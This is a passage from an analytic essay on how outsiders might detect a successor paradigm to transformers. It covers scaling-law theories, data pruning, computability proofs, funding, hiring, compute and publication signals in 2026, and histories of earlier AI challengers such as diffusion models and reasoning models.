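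With *P* tokens of training data, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√*P*. The longest context that a model can learn to use therefore grows as *P* to the power 1/(2β), and the data exponent is γ/(2β). The predicted exponent is 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on each matched these predictions to within the error, though the formula had not been adjusted to fit them. But the usable context in these tests was only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than in a modern language model.

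Cagnetta and colleagues suspect that many deep architectures, including state-space models (recurrent designs such as Mamba), share these exponents and differ only in their constants. That would explain why so few of the comparisons described earlier found a steeper curve. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is harder to explain. It is consistent with the theory if LSTMs don't meet one of its conditions, that a model quickly learns to use all the context its data can support. Kaplan's team at OpenAI saw something like this failure in 2020, when LSTMs matched transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

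On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks can learn from less data than transformers need according to the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues take this as a hint that an undiscovered class of methods might have larger exponents than the shared ones on real language too.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take a different view of the role of data. They argue that the exponents come from generic features of today's networks, and that data and architecture mostly change the constants. Their main example is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident, softmax weakens the signal that drives learning, and the loss from unfinished training falls as training time to the power −1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax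 inside attention. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives the view some support because it found power laws in the loss even when the data were random walks on graphs, which contain no obvious power law.

Combined with similar rules for width and depth, this account gives a compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167. The Chinchilla results are close, at 0.154 by one estimate, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their small transformers. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, which could explain the gap. They also expect a mixture of experts to leave the exponents unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the two studies cited by Forethought, in which the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with compute.

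It is still unsettled whether the data or softmax sets the slope of the curve, but on either view it would be unexpected for a new kind of layer, trained on the same text in the same way, to have a steeper one. If the data set the slope, the methods to watch are those that change what a system learns from, or how learning one thing helps with the next. If softmax sets it, challengers that don't use softmax are more interesting.

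### Beating the power law by choosing the data

One theory predicted a dramatic improvement before anyone had observed it. A power law implies that most new examples add little to what a model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues asked what would happen if a developer discarded the redundant examples.

"Beyond Neural Scaling Laws" (Sorscher et al., 2022) works out which training examples a developer should keep when a perceptron learns to copy another perceptron. The hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the two answers, are best when data are plentiful, but easy ones are better when data are scarce. Keeping a fixed share of the examples helps at first, but the error soon returns to the ordinary power law. If the developer discards a larger share as the collection grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number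 of examples kept.

However, the ranking of examples has to be nearly perfect. The team measured a ranking's quality as the angle between the boundary it assumes and the true one. With an error of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large collection brings no further benefit, and with 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. Beyond that point the power law returns. The "exponential" result also counts only the examples used in the final training run, not the much larger set that someone still has to collect.

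Experiments on three image collections showed the predicted pattern over a limited range. On ImageNet, the largest, the best methods could discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) later argued that methods which score each example separately cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 percent of the data or less.

In practice, larger training runs have called for less strict filtering. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that the right threshold depends on how much compute the developer will use, because a small, high-quality dataset loses its value when a model trains on it repeatedly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best threshold for language models also shifts with scale, even before any text repeats. These results don't strictly contradict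 Sorscher and colleagues, who let the dataset grow. But developers mostly spend more compute on a web that barely grows, so the most striking prediction from Sorscher and colleagues seldom applies to them.

Choosing data well has still made training much more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets and recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. They did not test whether better data steepened the curve, and they suspect that it matters less for larger models, which have room to absorb poor text. An observer who read the 2022 theory as a sign of a new paradigm would have been right that data selection mattered, but the developers of ordinary transformers adopted it and got the benefit.

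### Proofs of what an architecture can compute

Mathematicians can also prove that an architecture will never solve certain problems, however long it trains. The best-known limit for transformers concerns tracking a changing situation, such as where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences if it must answer without working through intermediate steps. The proof relies on a standard assumption about what shallow parallel circuits can compute.

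In 2024 Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty showed that the common state-space models have the same limit, even though they seem better suited to the job because they read in order and update a running summary. The models' designers made the update rule simple enough to run in parallel during training, but a rule that simple can't track the cups. A traditional recurrent network can track them with one layer.

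But transformers are better than state-space models at copying text. A transformer can access every earlier token, while a state-space model has only a summary of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random token carries about 15.6 bits of information, so a million-bit summary can hold at most about 64,000 random tokens. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in 2024. They also found that trained state-space models did worse than transformers even on passages much shorter than such a limit.

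These proofs would have been a poor guide to which method would win. The LSTM can track the cups and the transformer cannot, so an observer in 2017 who had known the theorem might well have expected the LSTM to win. The result on copying correctly pointed towards the transformer, but the recall experiments described earlier had already shown the same weakness in its rivals.

A proof shows whether suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. The proofs also usually concern inputs of unlimited length, while a model with more layers can handle any length that matters in practice. Developers can sometimes get round a limit without replacing the architecture. For example, a transformer can write out the position of the cups after each shuffle instead of answering at once, much as models that reason step by step do. Developers can also combine designs, as Merrill and others later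 did in Olmo Hybrid.

The most famous impossibility proof about neural networks misled people for years. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a layer removes that limit, but a practical way to train the extra layer became popular only in 1986. For an observer, a new impossibility proof about transformers is mostly useful as a list of tasks on which to test challengers.

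### A theory of the cortex

Steven Byrnes expects the decisive theory to come from studying the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. The same algorithm learns to see, speak, move and do science. In his view, anyone who understood this algorithm would have the missing method and could run it on a computer.

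Byrnes admits that nobody is visibly close. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's six or so layers do. Some come with simulations, but these are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes argues that simple ideas can take a long time to discover, in reply to the objection that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Causal inference, for example, confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

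The brain is good evidence that a very different learning algorithm exists. It is weaker evidence that a theory of the cortex alone would be enough, because a simulation might not work without the drives and rewards that other parts of the brain supply. A system's resemblance to the brain is not evidence that it has found the algorithm. In ARC Prize's tests, the puzzle-solver HRM did almost as well with an ordinary transformer in place of its brain-inspired modules.

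If the cortex uses one algorithm for everything, as Byrnes claims, a program built from the right theory should learn several unrelated skills, such as recognising objects, understanding speech and controlling an arm, without its designers changing it for each. It should also need much less experience than a well-tuned network with the same compute. Success at one task would be weak evidence for the theory, since specialised methods often manage that. The evidence would be stronger if the theory had also predicted something about real neurons that experimenters then confirmed.

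Such a test need not be expensive. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could train on something like a single gaming graphics card, and thinks much of the relevant work is already public, in papers and code about toy models. An outsider could therefore run the test. But a theory missing one essential part might produce a program that does nothing impressive, so a long run of failures would be weak evidence of how close the researchers were.

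### What must be in place before a method scales

The same problem affects challengers that have nothing to do with the brain. A method's loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude only if several conditions hold at once. The training goal must keep rewarding the model for finding more structure, with no easy way to score well otherwise. The data must contain learnable patterns ranging from common to very rare, so that there is always something left to learn. The network must be flexible enough to represent those patterns, and signals must pass through it without fading or exploding as it grows. The optimizer and its settings must stay stable, and the hardware and software must be able to run the full system.

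Language models trained to predict the next word happen to meet all of these. A method that meets all but one may not improve with scale at all. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with plain gradient descent, an older optimizer, on batches of more than 128 examples. They note that other researchers have since brought plain gradient descent's performance close to the standard optimizer's by using the right settings. Someone who had tried only the wrong settings would have concluded that the method itself was at fault.

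A flat scaling curve may mean that the idea is bad, or that one part is missing, in which case the curve could change abruptly when somebody supplies it. Theory can help determine which is true. For example, some world models learn to predict an abstract summary of the next video frame instead of its pixels. Without precautions, the network can get a perfect score by giving every frame the same summary. A convincing solution to that problem would be a more informative sign than another good result on a small benchmark.

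### Whether theory has come first

Deep learning has one good example of researchers using theory to identify a missing condition well before practical success. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter explained why recurrent networks could not learn from distant events. The learning signal is multiplied by a factor at each step back in time, so if each step keeps 90 percent of it, less than 0.003 percent is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to avoid this problem and published it in 1997. Google moved its translation service to LSTMs in 2016. Hochreiter's explanation was right, but it came 25 years before Google's move, so it would have been almost useless for judging when the change would come.

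With scaling laws, practice came before theory. Researchers had measured them by 2017 and built an industry on them after 2020, but Cagnetta and colleagues did not predict an exponent from text alone until 2026. The transformer also came before the theory that might explain its steeper scaling curve, so no theoretical sign preceded the one clear replacement in language modelling.

Theory has been more useful for deciding which experimental results to believe. The explanations of the exponent give some reason to expect less from a new layer than from a method that changes how a system learns from data, though they are too unsettled to give exact odds. Even rough odds matter. In the earlier replication example, raising the starting odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 increased the chance that the result was real, after a good replication, from 14 to 77 percent.

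## Hiring, funding, compute purchases and silence

Someone who has seen a promising unpublished result may act on it months before any paper appears, by changing jobs, investing, renting computers or telling colleagues to stop talking about it. Outsiders can see some of these actions, but people also do the same things for many other reasons, and those reasons were unusually strong in 2026.

### What a decision can reveal

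The people who ran an unpublished experiment know the most about it, followed by their managers and perhaps an investor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. For an outsider, their decisions are evidence of a good result to the extent that such a result would make those decisions more likely.

A large funding round is weak evidence of a breakthrough if famous researchers can often raise the money without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a famous researcher with a real breakthrough would raise a billion dollars nine times out of ten, and an equally famous one with only an idea would do so six times out of ten. The round is then only 1.5 times as likely if there is a breakthrough, so it raises a challenger's chance from 0.5 percent to about 0.75 percent. In the earlier example, a win in a small published experiment raised it to 2 percent.

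Investors can also pay very large sums for an approach they expect to fail. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised David Silver's company, values the company at $5.1 billion including the new money. The investors got about 22 percent of it. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, their share would be worth about $216 billion, and they would break even on average with about a 0.5 percent chance of success. If later funding rounds halved their share, they would need about a 1 percent chance.

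Some investors back several approaches at once. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, Ineffable, World Labs and Flapping Airplanes, which disagree about what AI needs. It also sells the chips such companies use, so it can profit without knowing which is right.

Reputation explains much of the rest. In *The Superlearner*, the venture firm Index Ventures calls its investment in Ineffable "the ultimate people bet" and lists Silver's prizes and nearly 300,000 citations, but no new experiment. Fashion also affects funding. When AMI raised money in March, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, according to the publication Transformer.

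Investors have also put a lot of money into new labs. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of more than 40 new research-first labs that had raised over $40 billion since 2024. A narrower count includes 29 labs that had raised $23 billion. Even if one of these labs eventually overtakes the current paradigm, the funding of the rest will have been a false alarm.

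Some of these companies are not challenging the current paradigm. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, raised $110 million in November 2026. According to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026), the company's system adjusts the instructions, tools and models that a customer already uses.

### The 2026 record

The table lists the main companies and what they had published when the money came.

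| Company | Money | Stated aim | Technical result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 | World models for "spatial intelligence" | A product that builds 3D worlds |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | World models with lasting memory that can reason and plan | None of its own; LeCun's earlier work at Meta |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million, March 2026 | Neurosymbolic AI for science | A demonstration described by the company |
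| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | A "superlearner" that needs no human data | None of its own; Silver's earlier work at DeepMind |
| Odyssey | $310 million, June 2026 | World models that simulate environments | Early interactive video models |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, January 2026; $1 billion, reported in October | Training with less data | None reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion, September 2024; later rounds | Safe superintelligence, by an undisclosed method | None, then or since |

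The figure for AMI's funding comes from the company's *Official launch* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company was less than three months old and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before their investment. It could build on earlier research at Meta, where LeCun's colleagues had used a world model called V-JEPA 2 to make a robot move objects it had never seen. But that work was already public, so the investment gave outsiders little reason to think better of the method.

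In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found British company filings showing that Ineffable had existed since November and that Silver had become a director on 16 January, 101 days before the company announced its funding. Anyone watching for Silver's name in November would have missed the company, because his friend, the entrepreneur Geordie Rose, had set it up. The filings gave early notice of a funding round, which is much less useful than early notice of a result.

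The British Business Bank, a state-owned investor that put in $20 million, confirms the $1.1 billion total. In September the company added six people it calls cofounders, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II in 2019. They may have seen something impressive before joining, but they may also have wanted to work with an old colleague who had just raised a billion dollars. They joined during a wider wave of departures from DeepMind.

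World Labs had the strongest technical record of these companies when it raised its $1 billion. Customers could already use its product, Marble, when the round was announced (World Labs, 2026). In September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) described a new model that improves as training compute grows. The model learns from images, video and 3D scenes as well as text, but it is a transformer, which makes World Labs one of the companies closest to the current paradigm.

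Later that month AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD was unusually well informed about the company because it had invested in February and, according to World Labs, its engineers had worked with the company since 2025 on training and running models on AMD chips. However, a chipmaker has good reason to buy a laboratory whose models run well on its hardware, even if those models never overtake language models.

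The evidence on the last two companies in the table is thinner. Rojas cites a Bloomberg report that Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months. Investors had time to look at private results during that period, but cofounder Asher Spector justified the price on economic grounds. He said that if demand for AI outgrows the supply of chips and data, getting 10 percent more from every chip would be worth a great deal. That would be just as true if the company only improved ordinary language models.

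Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, is reportedly worth $32 billion. It has not disclosed its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a challenger to the current paradigm.

The size of these rounds has little to do with published results. Founders with famous earlier work can raise large sums on that work alone. Unreasonable Labs had a demonstration, a strong and flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing, but raised about an eightieth as much as Ineffable. Transformer's journalists got a passable version of the same design from an ordinary language model. Emulate, founded by former DeepMind researchers, was reportedly in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

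### OpenAI hires Noam Shazeer

A leading laboratory's behaviour could be more revealing than an investor's, because the laboratory has more to lose from a new paradigm. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. It suggests that the transformer's position seems less secure if Shazeer is looking for a successor.

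New architecture research by Shazeer could easily end up improving the transformer rather than replacing it. Shazeer was the lead author of the 2017 paper that brought the mixture of experts to large language models, and in 2020 showed that gated linear units improve transformers. Developers built both ideas into the transformer. OpenAI would have good reason to pay for more improvements like these even if it expected nothing more.

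Companies also compete to hire Shazeer, so OpenAI's offer need not mean it has a secret result. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, the company he had cofounded, that brought him back to Google. OpenAI might have made its offer because it had a promising design and wanted help with it, or because it had none and wanted someone to find one. The second explanation fits the job description at least as well.

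A stronger sign would be OpenAI moving many of its best engineers and a large share of its computing power from its main models to a different kind of system. That would slow products that earn money, so managers would want good evidence first.

### What compute purchases can show

A new paradigm that keeps working as it is scaled up should need more and more compute, because each successful test justifies a larger one. Observers could look for a company that rents successively larger clusters. The cost of each step indicates at what point they would be likely to notice. The table assumes that a rented GPU does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour.

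| Size of training run | Cost | GPUs needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | $170 | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 | 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 1,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $170 million | 96,000 |

In the earlier worked example, the challenger passed the current paradigm at about 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size costs less than a small car, and no outsider would notice it. Compute orders would become noticeable only somewhere between the last two rows of the table, so they would be useful as an advance warning only if the crossover came late.

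Current funding rounds make these signs even harder to interpret. At these prices, $1.1 billion would pay for about six runs of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of today's frontier runs, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A company with that much money can go from small tests to a very large one without raising more, and it can rent a big cluster before it has results to justify one.

In June, seven weeks after Ineffable announced its funding, Google Cloud (2026) said that the company would use one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which contain Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips. Ineffable had published nothing by then, and a new laboratory with a billion dollars would want a large cluster whether or not its first experiments had gone well. Google also had reason to publicise the deal, both as the supplier and as an investor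 in Ineffable. A second, much larger order would be more informative, particularly if Ineffable had to raise new money to pay for it.

Unusual hardware purchases might be a clearer sign, especially if the hardware is of little use to a language model, such as chips that imitate the electrical pulses of neurons, or thousands of robots. Equipment for reinforcement learning would stand out less. Nvidia explains that reinforcement learning puts more strain on memory and on the connections between chips than ordinary pretraining does, because it produces its data as it goes instead of using a fixed dataset. But language model developers now use reinforcement learning too, so they need much the same equipment. Ineffable began on standard Nvidia systems.

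Even a large order is hard to spot in the current building boom. The biggest technology companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres and related spending, and a billion-dollar cluster is less than 0.1% of that. Some startups also get compute without buying it. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, gives Ineffable and other startups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

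A team developing a rival paradigm inside a leading laboratory could use the laboratory's existing GPUs, without ordering more. One percent of a 100,000-GPU cluster is 1,000 GPUs, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. And if Steven Byrnes is right that brain-like AI could train on something like one gaming graphics card, no one would notice the compute purchases. A lack of suspicious orders is therefore weak evidence that no rival paradigm is growing.

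### When researchers stop publishing

Silence has revealed a secret programme at least once. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. They reported it in an American journal, the *Physical Review*, and got no response. In early 1942 Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone had followed up the work. He found that nobody had, and that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

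Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold sensitive papers in 1940, and a committee of scientists advised journals on what to delay. The silence was noticeable because physicists had openly published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the year after its discovery. One professor going quiet would have meant very little, but many well-known physicists at different universities stopped publishing on fission at about the same time, while the journals kept appearing.

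The silence showed that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but not whether they would succeed. They did not achieve a controlled chain reaction until December 1942. Flyorov's letter came more than three years before the first bomb test in July 1945, but it is hard to say how much difference the letter made, because Soviet intelligence had already obtained information about British plans for a bomb in 1941. This is also a single success, and there are far fewer accounts of people who wrongly inferred a secret project from a gap in the literature.

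The same method would be much harder to use on AI laboratories today, because they routinely keep so much secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and more people for researchers to convince before release. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory. The last two are press accounts of internal rules, and companies still publish plenty of research, but they have most reason to hold back the results an observer would most want to see.

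A gap in a team's publications is weaker evidence of a change in its work if new rules have made it publish less often. Suppose a team used to publish 12 papers a year at random times. A three-month gap would occur by chance only about 5 percent of the time, so an observer might reasonably take notice. If new rules cut the rate to 2 papers a year, a three-month gap would occur about 61 percent of the time, and the observer would have to wait 18 months for a gap as surprising as the original one.

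A fixed embargo also delays the papers that do appear. Ryan Greenblatt's shortest estimate is that the change to a new paradigm would be visible for six months. If papers were the only sign, a six-month embargo could eliminate that warning period.

New companies have no publishing record, so their silence doesn't mark a change. Safe Superintelligence has published no research since 2024, which is consistent with its work going very well or very badly. Ineffable has also published nothing, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. FutureSearch thinks the first public result will most likely come around February 2028, with an 80 percent range from February 2027 to June 2030. It reasons that new training environments take a year or two to mature and that Silver prefers one big reveal, as with AlphaGo, to regular updates. On that forecast, another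 year of silence would be unsurprising and would be almost no evidence of how the work is going.

Silence would mean more from a group that had been open about a particular challenger. Pathway, for example, has published results for its 150-million-parameter model, and its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed the work at length with Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026). If Pathway published strong results from a larger model, then stopped writing about that work but kept publishing on other topics, outsiders would have some reason to wonder why. The reason might still be a patent application, a new customer or a disappointing experiment.

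### Which signs deserve attention

A sign is harder to fake when it is expensive to produce, and more useful when it rarely appears without a good result behind it. The signs below are ranked from strongest to weakest by judgement, since nobody has measured their error rates.

| Sign | How hard it is to fake | How often it would appear with nothing behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A series of ever larger compute orders for one method | Very hard, since each step costs many times more | Seldom |
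| A leading laboratory moves staff and computers away from its main models | Very hard, since it slows products that earn money | Seldom |
| A partner with access to private results invests much more | Hard | Sometimes |
| Several open research groups go quiet on one subject at once | Fairly hard, since it takes coordination | Sometimes, and more often under general secrecy |
| Senior researchers join a challenger | Fairly hard, since they give up good jobs | Often |
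| A famous founder raises a very large first round | Fairly hard, since the money is real | Very often |
| One laboratory publishes nothing | Easy | Very often |
| A company announces an ambitious aim or calls its system a world model | Very easy | Almost always |

The strongest signs are among the hardest to see. A laboratory doesn't have to disclose how it divides its computers between projects, and a company that had found something important would have good reason to keep its compute orders secret. Large funding rounds are easy to see because companies announce them, partly to attract staff.

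Several weak signs at one company can look more convincing than they are when one led to the others. Within a year of its formation, Ineffable had raised a record sum, rented a large cluster, hired senior researchers and published nothing. Silver's reputation helped to attract the money, the money paid for the cluster and the staff, and a well-funded company with no product has little need to publish. If the other three signs would have followed from the funding anyway, only the funding counts as evidence, and the factor of 1.5 used earlier raises a 1-in-200 chance to about 0.75 percent. Counting all four signs as separate evidence would raise it to about 2.5 percent.

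## Past challengers in AI, followed from first result to outcome

The ten histories below give a rough idea of how often early signs in AI are followed by success. Each starts from work that impressed people at the time and follows it forward, and some of the methods never got much further. Starting from the winners would make almost any early sign look reliable, since most successes had some hint that people remember afterwards.

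Each history has up to four dates. The first small-scale result is the experiment that made the method look promising. The first result at competitive scale is the first time the method matched or beat the best standard systems on a test the field took seriously. Wide adoption is the point at which many leading developers were using it. The first outside sign is the first public event that set the method apart from other promising ideas of its day, and choosing that event takes judgement. Lead time runs from that sign to the result at competitive scale.

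### Deep networks in speech and images

The Gaussian mixture model was the industry standard in speech recognition for 30 years, according to Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) in *Google voice search*. It identified the sound a speaker was making at each instant, and a hidden Markov model put the sounds in order. Researchers had tried neural networks in the late 1980s, but Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, describes the next 20 years as a dry spell.

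In December 2009 a Toronto group that included Geoffrey Hinton presented a much deeper network at a workshop, with up to eight hidden layers. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that it was only slightly better than the best existing system of its kind on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. But Microsoft researchers found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to study deep networks further.

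In October 2010 Microsoft's Dong Yu showed a version for larger vocabularies to colleagues in Asia. One of them, Frank Seide, joined the project, and together they scaled the method to thousands of hours of speech. At a conference in August 2011 they reported that it cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Microsoft put the method into a video search service in June 2012, which Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, calls the first commercial use. Google followed on Android phones within two months. In November 2012, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) presented the shared views of four research groups in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*.

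An outsider who judged the method by its small lead on TIMIT would have badly underestimated it. It was also unclear at first why the method worked. The Toronto recipe began by training each layer separately on unlabelled sound, which seemed essential, but Deng and colleagues report that this step later proved unnecessary when there was plenty of labelled speech. The first successful networks also replaced only the Gaussian mixture and left the rest of the recogniser largely unchanged, so in its first years the method would have looked much like a component that the old paradigm had absorbed.

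Image recognition followed about a year later. Convolutional networks had read handwritten digits since around 1990, but most researchers working on photographs relied on hand-designed features. In 2010 a group in Lugano, Switzerland, set a record on handwritten digits with a large network trained on a graphics processor. In August 2011 the same group won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, reaching 99.46 percent accuracy, compared with 98.84 percent for people.

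In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton showed that the method worked on ordinary photographs. Sceptics could still have doubted this after the earlier results, because traffic signs are a narrow problem. The new test was ImageNet, where a program has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Most of the leading entries used convolutional networks the next year, and Google Research lists another win for them in 2014.

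### The transformer and diffusion models

Outsiders had no warning before the transformer set its first record. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in June 2017. The same paper reported that it had beaten the previous best score on English-to-German translation by more than two points, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Small experiments could have shown the transformer's steeper scaling curve earlier, but nobody outside Google had the design to test until the paper came out.

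The transformer's main component, attention, had been public since September 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent network for translation. At the time, attention looked like an improvement to the existing paradigm. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrent network and kept attention, so the challenger was built around a component the incumbent already used.

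Transformers took longer to overtake recurrent networks outside translation. In June 2018, almost exactly a year after the transformer paper, OpenAI's first GPT model set records on 9 of 12 language tasks. Google's BERT followed in October, and a year later Google was using it to help interpret searches. Many other developers decided to scale up transformers because of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, the transformer's first big commercial success, but recurrent networks had already been behind for years by then.

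Diffusion models took much longer to become the leading method for generating images. They learn to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in March 2015 with results on small images. The leading method then was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. For about four years, adversarial networks improved quickly and diffusion attracted little attention, so an observer in 2018 could reasonably have listed it among the failures.

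In July 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used a method closely related to diffusion to reach a record score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced much better images with a simplified version of the 2015 diffusion approach. In May 2021 OpenAI's Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol beat the best adversarial network on ImageNet. Their model scored 4.59 and the adversarial network 6.95 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, on which lower scores are better. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought diffusion to the public in 2022.

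The lead time is 22 months if the first outside sign was Song and Ermon's record, or 11 months if it was the 2020 paper, which first made the original diffusion approach look competitive. To recognize the earlier sign, a reader in 2019 would have had to notice that the two methods were closely related, which researchers fully explained only later.

### Reasoning models, from Q* to o1

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. This method overtook the previous way of training the best models, although it is not a new paradigm in the sense used here. Its history is useful because the most prominent early sign came from a leak.

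In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. It raised a small model's score on grade-school math problems from 5.8 to 10.7 percent, still far below the best systems' scores. In November 2022 a DeepMind team lowered the best published error rate on the same problems from 16.8 to 12.7 percent with a related method. Few outsiders saw either paper as the start of a new direction, since dozens of other papers that year also improved language models' reasoning.

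On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some staff had warned the board about a powerful discovery. According to the report, some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough, although the model could only solve grade-school mathematics problems. Reuters could not verify these abilities. GPT-4 had already scored 92 percent on such problems in March, so the report's useful evidence of progress was the excitement of people who had seen the work, rather than the ability itself.

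The report gave few details about the method. Many readers guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*. OpenAI later described a simpler method, in which a model learns by reinforcement to produce a long chain of reasoning. Outsiders who planned around the guess would have prepared for a different system.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, just under ten months after the leak. On a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent on a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, in January 2025 along with much of its training method, and the other leading developers released reasoning models over the following months. The lead time would be 22 months if counted from DeepMind's 2022 paper, but an observer would have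 had to pick out that paper from all the others.

### Mixture of experts and a forecast that failed

A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks, or experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. It can therefore have many more parameters than an ordinary "dense" network without much more computation per token. The idea dates from 1991. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues used it between the layers of an LSTM, with up to 137 billion parameters, and beat the best language models of the day. The transformer arrived five months later, so researchers had to show that the idea also worked on the new architecture. Google did this in January 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which reached the same quality as a large dense transformer about four times faster.

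A year later came a prominent forecast that its advantage would eventually disappear. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with three ways of assigning tokens to experts. They fitted the loss *L* with

$$\log L = a\log N + b\log \hat{E} + c\,\log N\,\log \hat{E} + d$$

where *N* is the number of parameters that process each token and *Ê* is the number of experts, adjusted at the extremes. In their fits *b* was negative, so more experts lowered the loss, but *c* was positive, so the benefit shrank as *N* grew. The benefit reaches zero when *b* + *c* log *N* = 0, or

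$$N_{\text{cutoff}} = 10^{-b/c}$$

The forecast cutoff was 937 billion parameters for the best method and about 84 billion for the other two. GPT-3 already had 175 billion, so the forecast implied that two of the three methods would be useless at the largest scale.

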